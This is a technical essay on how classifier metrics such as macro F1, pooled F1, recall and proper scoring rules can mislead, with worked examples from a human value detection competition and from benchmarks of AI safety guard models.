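By macro F1, the best version improved on the baseline by 18%, and this is the gain that the team's abstract reports. By the official score, it only drew level. The version with survey definitions and extra weight on rare labels beats BERT on macro F1 and loses to it on the official score. Fang and colleagues publish both columns, so a reader can see the conflict. (The two versions without extra weights were not official entries.)

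The organisers' formula raised the BERT baseline's score by more than six points but raised the team's models by only about three, so by the theorem, the baseline's precision and recall must have been further out of balance across values. This undermines the idea that the two systems were equally good at finding each value, though it does not make BERT worse for every purpose. Fang and colleagues might also have scored higher officially if they had chosen their cut-offs for the official formula, so their disadvantage was partly due to a lack of information.

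The published scores for each value show that other teams were affected too. On the religious texts, three entries named Epicurus, LRL_NC and Noam Chomsky ranked below the BERT baseline, but their macro F1 scores are 0.23 to 0.24, against the baseline's 0.22. An entry named CSECU-DSG officially beat one named Arthur Caplan by 0.29 to 0.28, although CSECU-DSG scored zero on seven of the 20 values, including tradition, and Arthur Caplan scored zero on two. On macro F1, Arthur Caplan is ahead by 0.26 to 0.22.

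The F1 of averages weighs each category equally in one sense, since every value's precision and recall count the same in the two means. But it doesn't require a classifier to be both precise and sensitive on the same value, as a researcher would need in order to measure how often newspapers appeal to tradition.

### The 2024 competition and later papers

The next edition of the competition classified single sentences instead of arguments and used 19 values instead of 20. Touché's *Human Value Detection 2024* results page again ranks systems by "averaged F1-score" without giving a formula. This score can't be macro F1, because the winning run's official score is 0.39 while the mean of its 19 value scores is 0.36, a gap too large to come from rounding. It would make sense if the competition had kept the F1 of averages from the year before.

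The third run on the list has an official score of 0.37, two points below the winner. Its macro F1 is also 0.36. The winning run never correctly identified humility, whereas the third run had an F1 of 0.11 on it. The same team submitted both runs, so nobody lost a prize, but someone choosing a model to download would probably take the winner, even though it missed every case of humility.

Later papers on the same corpus appear to use macro F1. Yeste and Rosso describe their metric as F1 on the positive class, macro-averaged over the 19 labels. They compare their plain model, at 0.282, with an official score of about 0.28 for the best English entry in the competition. If that official score is an F1 of averages, the entry's macro F1 can only be the same or lower, so the comparison is, if anything, unfair to Yeste and Rosso. Their best result, from several models voting together, is 0.332.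 Against the winner's official 0.39 it looks six points behind, but on macro F1 the distance is about three. (The systems also differ in more basic ways, since Yeste and Rosso worked only with English translations and limited themselves to one consumer graphics card.)

A three-point difference is large in this field. *Do Schwartz Higher-Order Values Help Sentence-Level Human Value Detection?* (2026) reports that choosing a separate decision threshold for each value raises macro F1 by up to 0.05, and that combining small models raises it by up to 0.02. A change of formula can therefore be mistaken for a research advance. Chen and colleagues compare their macro F1 of 0.44 on American arguments with a BERT score from an earlier paper by Kiesel's group, and the comparison is sound only if both figures come from the same formula.

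By any of these measures, the best programs remain poor at recognising the rarer values in a single sentence.

### What macro F1 hides

Macro F1 weights every class equally, but the average can still hide a class that the classifier never identifies correctly. Suppose a moderation tool classifies 1,000 posts, of which 500 are harmless, 490 are insults and 10 are threats. It labels all the harmless posts and insults correctly but labels every threat as an insult.

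| Class | Cases | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 500 | 1.00 |
| Insult | 490 | 0.99 |
| Threat | 10 | 0.00 |

Its macro F1 is 0.66, and any three-class system can score almost two-thirds without ever finding one of the classes. A tool with an F1 of 0.66 on each class would get the same score, but it would catch most of the threats if its precision and recall were similar. Weighted F1 is 0.985, which hides the problem completely. Macro F1 at least looks mediocre here, but one failed class lowers it less as the number of classes grows. With 20 classes, a system that is perfect on 19 and never finds the last can score 0.95.

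Macro recall has the same weakness despite passing all of Opitz's tests. In a 2017 competition on classifying tweets as positive, negative or neutral, the organisers ranked 37 systems by macro recall. Opitz compares one of the two joint winners with the system in fifth place:

| | Recall on the three classes | Macro recall | Geometric mean of recalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint winner | 87.8%, 51.4%, 65.2% | 68.1% | 66.5% |
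| Fifth place | 69.8%, 64.0%, 66.8% | 66.9% | 66.8% |

The winner found barely half of the tweets in its worst class, while the fifth-placed system found at least 64% in every class and had the highest accuracy of the eight leading systems. An evaluator who cares about the worst class could use the geometric mean, which multiplies the n recalls together and takes the nth root. A single recall of zero makes the score zero, as it would for the tool that never finds threats.

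That severity is a drawback when a class has few test cases, because one unlucky miss could wipe out an otherwise good score. The metric is also harder to explain to a layperson. Reporting the lowest class recall beside the mean would mostly serve the same purpose.

### Classes with one case, or none

Equal weighting also has a drawback, as the third test set of the 2023 value competition shows. The set contained 80 arguments from *New York Times* articles about the coronavirus. Three of the 20 values (stimulation, tradition and power over resources) did not occur in it, and the leaderboard shows a dash for them.

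An evaluator can score an absent class as zero, which penalises a classifier for failing to find something that isn't there. If the evaluator skips the class instead, false alarms on it don't lower the score, so a program could label every article with tradition without losing a point. The organisers evidently skipped the three absent values, because the program that always answers "yes" has an official score of 0.15, which matches an average over 17 values. It would have scored 0.13 if the absent values had counted as zero.

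Skipping absent classes also makes subsets hard to compare, because each average covers a different list of classes. The problem is worse for smaller subsets. Chen and colleagues give separate macro F1 scores for 503 American, 100 Chinese, 100 Indian and 50 African arguments. A value that appears in 2% of arguments will be absent from a set of 50 more than a third of the time. A fairer method would leave absent classes out of the F1 average but report their false alarm rate separately.

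A class with a single case can be worse than one with none. Judging by the scores, only one of the *New York Times* arguments expressed interpersonal conformity. Every system's F1 on that value was 1, 0.67, 0.5 or 0, which are the scores for finding a single case with zero, one or two false alarms, or missing it. A system called Hitachi found the case with no false alarms, and one called Adam Smith missed it.

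Hitachi came first on this test set with an official score of 0.34, and Adam Smith, the winner of the main competition, came fifth with 0.27. Their macro F1 scores are 0.31 and 0.25, but both systems average 0.27 across the 16 values other than interpersonal conformity. Hitachi's lead in macro F1 therefore rests on one argument from one newspaper article. Weighted F1 would have given that argument little influence. This is the strongest practical reason for using weighted F1 on small test sets, though an evaluator could get a steadier macro score by collecting more examples of the rare values.

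### Averaging over benchmarks

Developers often test a classifier on several benchmarks and face the same choice when they combine the results. The Qwen Team's headline figure for its guard model is a mean over seven sets of prompts, so each set counts equally. Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali instead put all 79,331 samples into one confusion matrix, so large sources count for more.

Suppose a guard catches 95% of 10,000 toxic comments in one benchmark and 40% of 200 conversations about self-harm in another. Its mean recall is 67.5%, and its pooled recall is 93.9%. A developer who reports only the pooled figure hides the failure on self-harm almost completely. The mean shows that something is wrong, but the developer could raise it by adding two more benchmarks of toxic comments, because the mean weights every benchmark equally, even when several are similar.

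Neither weighting is inherently correct. A benchmark's size usually reflects how much data its creators could collect, and the number of benchmarks on a topic reflects how many researchers found it interesting. An operator can justify pooling if the combined cases resemble its own traffic, or a plain mean if each benchmark represents a different risk of similar importance.

The choice of weighting can change a ranking. In the value competition, the Hitachi team scored 0.51, 0.34 and 0.34 on the three test sets, and the Confucius team scored 0.53, 0.31 and 0.31. Hitachi leads by 0.40 to 0.38 if each set counts equally, but Confucius leads by 0.49 to 0.48 if each set is weighted by its number of arguments (1,576, 279 and 80). Kiesel and colleagues avoided the issue by ranking teams on the main set and listing results for the other two separately.

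Unlike with recall, one guard can have a higher F1 than another on every benchmark but a lower F1 on the pooled cases. Suppose two benchmarks each contain 100 harmful and 500 benign prompts.

| | Guard X | Guard Y |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark A: harmful prompts caught | 90 | 89 |
| Benchmark A: false alarms | 10 | 11 |
| Benchmark A: F1 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Benchmark B: harmful prompts caught | 100 | 20 |
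| Benchmark B: false alarms | 300 | 0 |
| Benchmark B: F1 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Mean of the two F1 scores | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| F1 on the pooled prompts | 0.54 | 0.68 |

Guard X has a higher F1 than guard Y on both benchmarks, but its F1 is 14 points lower when the evaluator pools them. The denominator of F1 is the number of flags plus the number of harmful cases, so a benchmark counts more toward a guard's pooled score when the guard raises more flags on it. Guard X raises 400 flags on benchmark B, where its F1 is low, while guard Y raises only 20 there.

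On the pooled prompts, X catches 95% of the harm, but only 38% of its flags are correct. Y catches 55% of the harm, and 91% of its flags are correct. A service that sends flags to human reviewers might well prefer X, while one that blocks users automatically might prefer Y. Neither the mean of 0.65 nor the pooled 0.54 shows this tradeoff between catching harm and avoiding false flags.

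## Can a classifier that flags everything score well?

A guard that flags every conversation can have a high F1 on the harmful class, even though it doesn't distinguish harmful conversations from harmless ones. Its score is a constant baseline, meaning the score of a classifier that gives the same answer to every case. A guard that clears every conversation is equally uninformative, but its F1 is zero.

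Let π be the prevalence of harmful cases. A guard that flags everything catches all the harm, so its recall is 1. The share of its flags that are right equals the share of cases that are harmful, so its precision is π. Its F1 is therefore

F1 of flagging everything = 2 × π × 1 / (π + 1) = 2π / (1 + π)

| Prevalence of harm | F1 | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.02 | 1% | 0.50 |
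| 10% | 0.18 | 10% | 0.50 |
| 25% | 0.40 | 25% | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 75% | 0.86 | 75% | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 90% | 0.50 |

Flagging everything gives a recall of 1 and a specificity of 0, so balanced accuracy, the mean of the two, is 0.5 at any prevalence. A classifier that flags a random share q of cases also averages 0.5, because its recall is q and its specificity is 1 − q.

The baseline hardly matters for F1 when harm is rare, but many safety benchmarks are at least half harmful.

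### The baseline on R-Judge

Wang and colleagues calculated the constant baseline for R-Judge, the benchmark of agent records. In the release they tested, 301 of 571 records (52.7%) are unsafe, so always answering "unsafe" scores 0.690. Five of the 21 models with enough valid output scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.57.

The table compares four of the models with the baseline. All the recall figures, and the F1 figures for every model except o3-mini, are calculated from the published specificity and balanced accuracy.

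| | Recall | Specificity | Balanced accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "unsafe" | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| o3-mini | 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.39 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

OpenAI's o3-mini correctly labeled 97% of the safe records, more than any other model, but it missed almost half of the unsafe ones, so its F1 of 0.702 is barely above the baseline. Llama 3.1 8B labeled nearly everything unsafe and has practically the same F1, so a developer choosing between them by F1 would have no reason to prefer either.

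Wang and colleagues say all five models below the baseline can tell safe records from unsafe ones. The scores support this for GPT-4.1 nano (balanced accuracy 0.59) and Mistral Nemo (0.63), but not for Claude 3 Haiku, whose score of 0.51 is within sampling error of guessing on a test of this size.

The choice of metric also affects whether more knowledgeable models appear to be better judges of safety. Across 20 models, scores on the MMLU exam had a rank correlation of 0.76 with F1 on R-Judge, but only 0.16 with specificity.

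F1 on the unsafe class is still a common headline figure. *RePolicy* (2026), which presents a guard for AI agents, averages it over six benchmarks, including R-Judge. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that reason before answering, treats a high F1 as a sign that a guard blocks unsafe content and lets safe content through. But a high F1 doesn't show that a guard lets safe content through on any test set where most cases are unsafe. *TRACE* also defines false positive and false negative rates, which would expose a guard that flags everything.

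*GuardNet* (Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues, 2026) reports an F1 of 0.667 for one of its networks on JBB-Behaviors, a set of 100 harmful and 100 benign requests. Flagging all 200 would give exactly the same score. The match is suspicious but may be a coincidence, since the paper gives this network a false positive rate of only 10%. F1 alone cannot show whether the network flags everything.

### Why F1 favours flagging

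Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, worked out which decision threshold gives the highest F1. Their result is easiest to see if the formula is written as

F1 = 2 × true positives / (flags + harmful cases)

Suppose a guard's F1 is currently F, and it could flag one more case that has a probability s of being harmful. On a large test set, the extra flag adds 2s to the expected numerator and 1 to the denominator. It therefore raises F1 only if 2s is greater than F, or

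s > F / 2

The threshold that maximizes F1 is half the best F1 the classifier can achieve. A classifier whose best F1 is 0.8 should flag every case it gives more than a 0.4 probability of being harmful, and one whose best F1 is 0.3 should flag every case above 0.15. The threshold cannot exceed 0.5, because F1 cannot exceed 1. This rule assumes the probabilities are calibrated, so that, for example, 30% of the cases given a probability of 0.3 are harmful.

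A classifier that has learned nothing can only give every case the same probability, π. If it flags c of n cases, its expected F1 is

2cπ / (nπ + c)

which rises with every extra flag. Maximising F1 therefore means flagging everything, however rare harm is. This is the wrong behaviour for most uses, since a guard that can't recognise a rare harm would do less damage by never reporting it.

Lipton and colleagues saw this happen when they trained a program to tag medical articles with terms from a list of 26,853, choosing a threshold for each term to maximise macro F1. The program could not recognise articles about the platypus, so its best F1 on "Platypus" was below 0.0005 and its threshold was lower still. As a result, the program tagged 980 articles "Platypus", almost as many as it tagged "Adult". One bad term among thousands hardly affects the average. A value detector with a separate threshold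 for each value could also flag a rare value far too often if it can't recognise that value.

The rule also makes the verdict on one text depend on the other texts in the batch. The rule flags a post with a 10% probability of being harmful if it is the riskiest in its batch. If all the others have a probability of 50%, the best F1 is about 0.67 and the threshold about 0.33, so the same post passes. A moderator would find it hard to justify this to the person who wrote the post.

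### Choosing the threshold on the test set

An evaluator who picks the threshold after seeing the test labels also benefits from luck. Suppose a program gives random risk scores to ten posts, two of them harmful. The best policy fixed in advance is to flag all ten, for an F1 of 0.33. If the evaluator tries every threshold and keeps the best, the result depends on where the two harmful posts fall in the ranking. If they come first and second, F1 is 1. Averaged over all 45 possible pairs of positions, the best F1 is 0.50, although the scores contain no information.

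Lipton and colleagues call this a winner's curse, because the threshold that scores best on one sample usually does worse on the next. The effect shrinks as the test set grows, but slowly when harm is rare. By their analysis, a threshold that flags almost nothing can outscore the best one by luck until the sample has roughly 1/π² cases, where π is the prevalence of harm. That is about 10,000 cases at 1% prevalence and a million at 0.1%.

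Tuning also distorts comparisons when only some of the classifiers have a threshold to tune. Google's *ShieldGemma* (2024) gives an "optimal F1" for models that output probabilities, which is presumably the highest F1 at any threshold, and an ordinary F1 for models that answer only yes or no. On two public benchmarks, the middle-sized ShieldGemma averages 4.3 points more than WildGuard, which belongs to the second group. Some of that lead may come from the threshold. (On one of the two, ToxicChat, WildGuard is ahead anyway, by 0.708 to 0.694.)

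The size of this advantage varies. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), which tests guards in Southeast Asian languages, found that the same ShieldGemma model's F1 peaked at a threshold near 0.1 and fell as the threshold rose further. For *ShieldGemma 2* (2025), a later model that screens images, Google reports that replacing the optimal threshold with a plain yes or no lowered F1 by only 0.8%.

One remedy is to use the same threshold for every model. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (2026) fixes it at 0.5 and rejects the "common practice" of tuning each model's threshold to its best point before comparing them. This removes the luck, but it penalises models that tend to assign low probabilities, as ShieldGemma evidently did in the Southeast Asian tests.

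A fairer method is to tune every model by the same rule on separate data. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026), which presents a guard that decides when an agent should ask a human for permission, first shows test-set results for a range of thresholds. It then repeats the experiment with a threshold chosen on development data by a criterion declared in advance, evaluates it once on each test set, and reaches the same main conclusions.

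### From the test set to real traffic

Even a threshold chosen honestly may suit only the mix of cases on which the developer chose it. Suppose a guard has a recall of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 5%. Its precision at prevalence π is

precision = 0.90π / (0.90π + 0.05(1 − π))

The table shows what happens to this guard on 100,000 conversations.

| Prevalence | Harmful conversations caught | False alarms | Precision | F1 |
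|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45,000 | 2,500 | 95% | 0.92 |
| 10% | 9,000 | 4,500 | 67% | 0.77 |
| 1% | 900 | 4,950 | 15% | 0.26 |
| 0.1% | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% | 0.03 |

The guard's balanced accuracy is 0.925 in every row. A developer could truthfully report a precision of 95% on a balanced test set, but at a prevalence of 0.1%, a moderator would have to read 56 flagged conversations to find one harmful one. For half of its flags to be correct at that prevalence with the same recall, the guard could wrongly flag only about one in 1,100 benign conversations.

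A false positive rate of 5% is realistic. *Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions* (2025) tested SHIELD, a system that supervises companion chatbots, on about 500 conversations, of which 12.9% were concerning. SHIELD caught 59.4% of those and wrongly flagged 5.1% of the others, so 63.3% of its flags were correct. If only 1% of the conversations had been concerning, the same error rates would have made about 11% of its flags correct.

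*Gate AI* (2026), an evaluation of a security filter for language models, limits the false positive rate to 1% because operators report that people start to ignore alerts above roughly that rate. But this limit is not strict enough to keep precision high when harm is very rare. At that limit, with a recall of 0.90, precision would be 48% if 1% of inputs were harmful and 8% if 0.1% were.

Not every guard can reach such a low false positive rate by raising its threshold. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) examined a guard that reasons before giving its verdict. Because 99.8% of its scores were at zero or one, adjusting the threshold could change very few of its verdicts. With false positives limited to 1%, it kept only about a tenth of its recall, a loss that a good F1 at the default threshold would not have revealed.

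The threshold that maximises F1 also rises as harm becomes rarer. Nikolopoulos (2025), in *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts*, simulated a forecaster, keeping the distributions of its scores for events and non-events fixed and varying only how common events were. The best threshold for F1 rose from about 0.55 when 1% of cases were events to 0.99 when one in a million was. In real borrower data, it ranged from 0.16 to 0.71 and rose as the share who defaulted fell from 6.6% to 0.1%.

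The thresholds in Nikolopoulos can exceed the 0.5 limit from Lipton and colleagues because that limit applies to calibrated probabilities, and Nikolopoulos left the scores unchanged as events became rarer. If a score of 0.71 is a true probability when 6.6% of borrowers default, the same score corresponds to a probability of only about 3% when 0.1% do. A guard developer who maximises F1 on a half-harmful test set will likewise choose a threshold too low to maximise F1 on real traffic.

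Nikolopoulos sees this drift as a flaw in F1 and proposes metrics whose best threshold stays fairly stable. The proposal makes sense if missing an event does more harm when such events are rarer, which Nikolopoulos argues is true of financial crises. But if every missed threat is equally bad, a platform should raise its threshold on unadjusted scores as threats become rarer, because each flag is then more likely to be a false alarm.

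### Opposite errors

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) combines seven safety benchmarks into one test, with about 200 items from each. Hu made roughly half the items harmful so that a model could not look strong just by flagging everything. The last column of the table is calculated from the two error rates, assuming an even split between harmful and harmless items.

| Model | Accuracy | Benign items flagged | Harmful items missed | F1 on the unsafe class |
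|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54% | 85% | 8% | 0.67 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 68% | 10% | 54% | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 86% | 19% | 9% | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 86% | 10% | 19% | 0.85 |

Llama 3.1 8B flagged 85% of the benign items, including a sentence in which someone describes coming out to their parents as hard but freeing. OLMo 2 7B missed 54% of the harmful ones, including a statement that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools. The accuracy figures show that both models are weak, but not that Llama would silence innocent users while OLMo would let abuse through. Llama has the lower accuracy but the higher F1 on the unsafe class, and its F1 of 0.67 is what a classifier would get by flagging everything.

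The problem also occurs with stronger models. Qwen2.5 32B and GPT-5.4 mini have nearly equal accuracy, but Qwen flags almost twice as many benign items as GPT-5.4 mini and misses fewer than half as many harmful ones.

These error rates partly depend on the prompt. Models answered by choosing A or B, and when Hu swapped the letters, the direction of error reversed in 4 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. All four involved OLMo 2 7B or Google's Gemma 2 9B.

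To choose between models, Hu gives each false alarm a cost of 1 and each miss a cost of λ, so that

average cost = (1 − π) × false positive rate + π × λ × miss rate

Hu compared models at five prevalences, from 1% to 50%, weighting a miss 1, 5 or 10 times as heavily as a false alarm (λ). OLMo 2 7B had the lowest weighted error in 5 of the 15 combinations, all with a prevalence of 10% or less. But the comparison omits the other constant classifier, which clears everything and has a weighted error of πλ. It would beat OLMo in all five combinations. At 1% prevalence with λ = 10, for example, its weighted error is 0.10 and OLMo's is 0.15. By this formula, a miss would have to be about 20 times as bad as a false alarm before any of the six general-purpose models was worth running at that prevalence. A miss may well be more than 20 times as bad for a credible threat of violence, but it probably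 isn't for a mild insult.

### Does recall matter most?

Harsh and colleagues rank guards by recall because they consider a miss worse than a false alarm, and their results partly support this. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard was right in 81% of its flags but missed 75% of the unsafe samples. Precision cannot make up for that many misses in a guard meant to stop harm.

Recall, however, is even easier to game than F1 when it is used to rank guards. A program that flagged everything would have a recall of 100% and rank above all 14 models. Flagging a lot also helps real models. PoliteGuard, a small classifier built to detect rudeness, has a balanced accuracy of 0.525, close to guessing, but it ranks ninth by recall because it flags more than half of all inputs. ShieldGemma ranks eleventh, even though its balanced accuracy is higher, at 0.67.

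Switching to F1 would not solve the problem on this benchmark. Because 54.7% of the samples are unsafe, flagging everything gets an F1 of 0.71, higher than 8 of the 14 models. Three of the benchmark's four sources contain only unsafe samples, so flagging everything gets a perfect F1 on them. The fourth, RealToxicityPrompts, contains both safe and unsafe samples, and only five models score above the 0.637 that flagging everything gets there.

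The baseline also explains much of what happened when Harsh and colleagues changed the toxicity score above which a sample counts as unsafe. The table gives F1 for the two models with the highest recall.

| Cut-off | Unsafe samples | Always "unsafe" | Qwen3Guard | Nemotron Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 90.6% | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| 0.4 | 79.3% | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 54.7% | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
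| 0.6 | 32.0% | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| 0.7 | 24.4% | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Harsh and colleagues justify their cut-off of 0.5 by saying that F1 peaks there. For these two models, F1 peaks at 0.4, where flagging everything would score higher than either model. Most of the change in F1 from row to row comes from prevalence, so a peak in F1 is a poor reason to choose a cut-off.

Which guard to choose depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, which Harsh and colleagues do not say. Qwen3Guard has higher recall than Nvidia's Nemotron Safety (84% against 77%), but it also flags more of the safe samples (46% against 31%). On the benchmark, that means about two extra false alarms for each extra harmful sample caught, which most operators would accept. If only 1% of samples were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, it would mean about 220, or fewer if ordinary traffic contains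 fewer borderline cases. Comparing the guards' recall at the same false positive rate would still prioritize catching harm, as Harsh and colleagues do, without rewarding a guard for flagging more of everything.

### Measures without a threshold

An evaluator cannot raise the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) by choosing a convenient threshold, because it summarises precision at every level of recall. Flagging everything does not inflate it either. A random ranking has an expected AUPRC about equal to the prevalence, which is 0.5 on a balanced test set, whereas flagging everything in that set gives an F1 of 0.67.

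*POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 guards and reported F1, recall and the false positive rate instead of AUPRC, for two reasons. Many commercial guards, such as Microsoft's and Amazon's, return a verdict without a score. Other guards give probabilities for the words of their verdict, but there is no clear evidence that these are calibrated.

The first reason is sound, because one verdict per case is not enough to draw a curve. The second is weaker, because AUPRC depends only on how a guard ranks the cases, and a guard with badly calibrated scores can still rank them well. A better objection is that some guards score nearly every case zero or one, which leaves little to rank.

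Neither reason favours F1 over other metrics that work with plain verdicts. Kang and colleagues also report recall and the false positive rate, which are enough to calculate balanced accuracy. Their F1 scores are hard to interpret without a baseline. Because they balanced the test set by generating a safe counterpart for each unsafe example, flagging everything should score about 0.67. The smallest version of Llama Guard 3 has an F1 between 0.46 and 0.52 and a recall between 0.44 and 0.53 in all 12 areas of the main results, which is close to random guessing. On computer code, the best of the 19 guards has an F1 of 0.64, so a program that flagged every request would have outscored all of them.

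## What does the theory of scoring rules say a score should reward?

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, described how weather forecasters could ignore the official score or start "playing the system", because predicting a forecast's effect on the score is often easier than predicting the weather. Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, wanted a scoring method that would not influence forecasters in undesirable ways, and found one for forecasts stated as probabilities. Statisticians later built the idea into a general theory of what a forecaster or classifier would have to do to get the best expected score. It is also useful to ask what would earn the best expected score under accuracy, F1 and the different treatments of missing verdicts.

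### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule gives a forecast a number once the outcome is known. Suppose a guard reports a probability p that a conversation is harmful, while the true probability, given everything the guard can detect, is q. Write S(p, q) for the expected score, with higher scores being better. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call the rule proper if

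S(q, q) ≥ S(p, q) for all p and q

and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when p = q. Under a proper rule, no other report beats the true probability. Under a strictly proper rule, every other report does worse. A rule that gave every forecast five points would be proper, since honesty costs nothing, but it would not be strictly proper or of any use.

The Brier score is a penalty, so lower is better. It is (1 − p)² if the case is harmful and p² if it is benign. (Brier's original formula adds the squared errors for both classes, which doubles the figure.) The expected penalty is

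q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q − 2pq + p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The guard's report affects only the term (p − q)², which is zero if p = q and positive otherwise. The Brier score is therefore strictly proper. The table shows the penalties for a conversation with a 30% chance of being harmful.

| Reported probability | Penalty if harmful | Penalty if benign | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
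| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 |

Without the squaring, the guard would do best by rounding every probability to 0 or 1. If the penalty were the plain distance between the report p and the outcome, its expected value would be q + p(1 − 2q). For the same conversation, that is 0.42 for an honest report of 0.3 and 0.30 for a report of zero. Gneiting and Raftery warn that the linear score, a close relative of this rule, is intuitively appealing but improper.

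In Brier's own example, it rained on three of the ten occasions forecast. On the doubled scale, the forecaster scored 0.19. Always forecasting a 30% chance of rain would have scored 0.42, and always forecasting "no rain" with certainty would have scored 0.60, despite being right on seven of the ten occasions.

A raw Brier score can look good simply because harm is rare. If 1% of conversations are harmful, a guard that reports 1% for all of them scores 0.0099. Forecasters therefore often report a skill score, the fraction by which a forecast reduces the penalty of a reference forecast. In Brier's example, the skill score is 1 − 0.19/0.42, or 55%. Gneiting and Raftery point out that skill scores are generally improper, though for the Brier score the benefit from gaming them becomes negligible with many independent forecasts. They also warn that raw scores are directly comparable only when the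 forecasters faced exactly the same cases.

### One curve for every proper rule

There are infinitely many proper rules. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), a review of the theory, credits McCarthy with a general description of them in 1956, and Leonard Savage published the best-known version in 1971. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains Savage's version with a picture. Draw a convex curve G, one that never bends downwards, over the probabilities from 0 to 1. To score a report p, draw the tangent that touches the curve at p. Its height at the right-hand edge is the score if the case is harmful, and its height at the left-hand edge is the score if the case is benign:

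score if harmful = G(p) + (1 − p) × G′(p)

score if benign = G(p) − p × G′(p)

where G′(p) is the slope at p. If the true probability is q, the expected score is the height of the tangent at q. A convex curve never dips below its tangents, so the highest tangent at q is the one that touches the curve there, which is the one the guard gets by reporting q. The Brier score, with its sign reversed so that higher is better, comes from the curve G(p) = −p(1 − p).

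The logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, is also strictly proper. It penalises confident mistakes far more heavily than the Brier score does, and without limit. Suppose guard A gives the right answer a probability of 0.8 in each of 100 cases, while guard B gives it 0.99 in 97 cases and 0.0001 in the other three. B has the lower Brier penalty (0.030 against 0.040), but A has the lower logarithmic penalty (0.22 against 0.29). *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) reports a similar disagreement between scoring rules over two real forecasts, and gives no obvious reason to prefer one strictly proper rule to all others.

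### Accuracy, costs and F1

Accuracy is also a proper scoring rule, but not a strictly proper one. If a guard flags whatever it gives more than a 50% probability of being harmful, its expected accuracy is G(p) = max(p, 1 − p), a V-shaped curve. Every report above 0.5 lies on the same straight arm and has the same tangent, so reports of 0.51 and 0.99 get the same score. Accuracy therefore rewards a guard for reporting a probability on the right side of the threshold, but not for reporting its exact confidence.

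The right side also depends on costs. Suppose, as in Hu's comparison of models, that a false alarm costs 1 and a miss costs λ. Clearing a conversation has an expected cost of λq and flagging it has an expected cost of 1 − q, so the guard should flag it if

q > 1 / (1 + λ)

The best threshold is 50% only if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the guard should flag every conversation with more than a 10% chance of being harmful. A guard tuned for accuracy would clear a conversation with a 40% chance of being harmful.

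Strictly proper rules cover every possible weighting of misses against false alarms, so the score isn't tied to one. We can picture one operator for each threshold θ between 0 and 1, who counts a miss as a loss of 1 − θ and a false alarm as a loss of θ. If a harmful conversation gets a probability of 0.3, all the operators with thresholds above 0.3 miss it. Their losses add up to (1 − 0.3)² / 2, which is half the Brier penalty. The Brier score is therefore twice the average loss across operators whose thresholds are spread evenly. Gneiting and Raftery trace this view to a 1989 paper by Schervish and note that the logarithmic score gives extra weight to thresholds near 0 and 1.

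An even spread of thresholds is a strange assumption for safety work. Operators who consider a miss at least nine times as bad as a false alarm have thresholds of 0.1 or less, which make up only a tenth of the range. An evaluator could put more weight on low thresholds, and the score would still be proper.

An evaluator who knows the cost ratio can calculate the expected cost. *Proper local scoring rules* (2011) observes that any decision problem generates a proper scoring rule, and the decision to flag or clear generates expected cost. Expected cost also works for guards that give verdicts without probabilities. The table applies it to the thousand conversations from the earlier example, of which 100 are harmful.

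| Policy | Misses | False alarms | Cost if λ = 1 | Cost if λ = 10 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard, missing verdicts cleared | 49 | 42 | 91 | 532 | 0.53 |
| Guard, missing verdicts blocked | 9 | 102 | 111 | 192 | 0.62 |
| Clear everything | 100 | 0 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.00 |
| Flag everything | 0 | 900 | 900 | 900 | 0.18 |

Blocking the conversations without a verdict gives a higher F1 than allowing them. But blocking them results in less expected harm only if a miss is more than 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm. If the two are equally bad, a guard that blocks these conversations does more expected harm than having no guard.

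F1 contains a cost ratio too, but a concealed one that changes with the quality of the classifier. Since the best threshold for F1 is F/2, where F is the best F1 the classifier can reach, setting F/2 equal to 1 / (1 + λ) gives

λ = 2/F − 1

A developer who tunes for F1 treats a miss as 1.2 times as bad as a false alarm if the best achievable F1 is 0.9, three times as bad if it is 0.5, and nine times as bad if it is 0.2. The effects of these errors on people don't justify this weighting. The weighting varies because F1 is a ratio of totals over the whole test set and can't be calculated by adding a fixed number of points for each kind of verdict, so the value of one correct flag depends on every other verdict.

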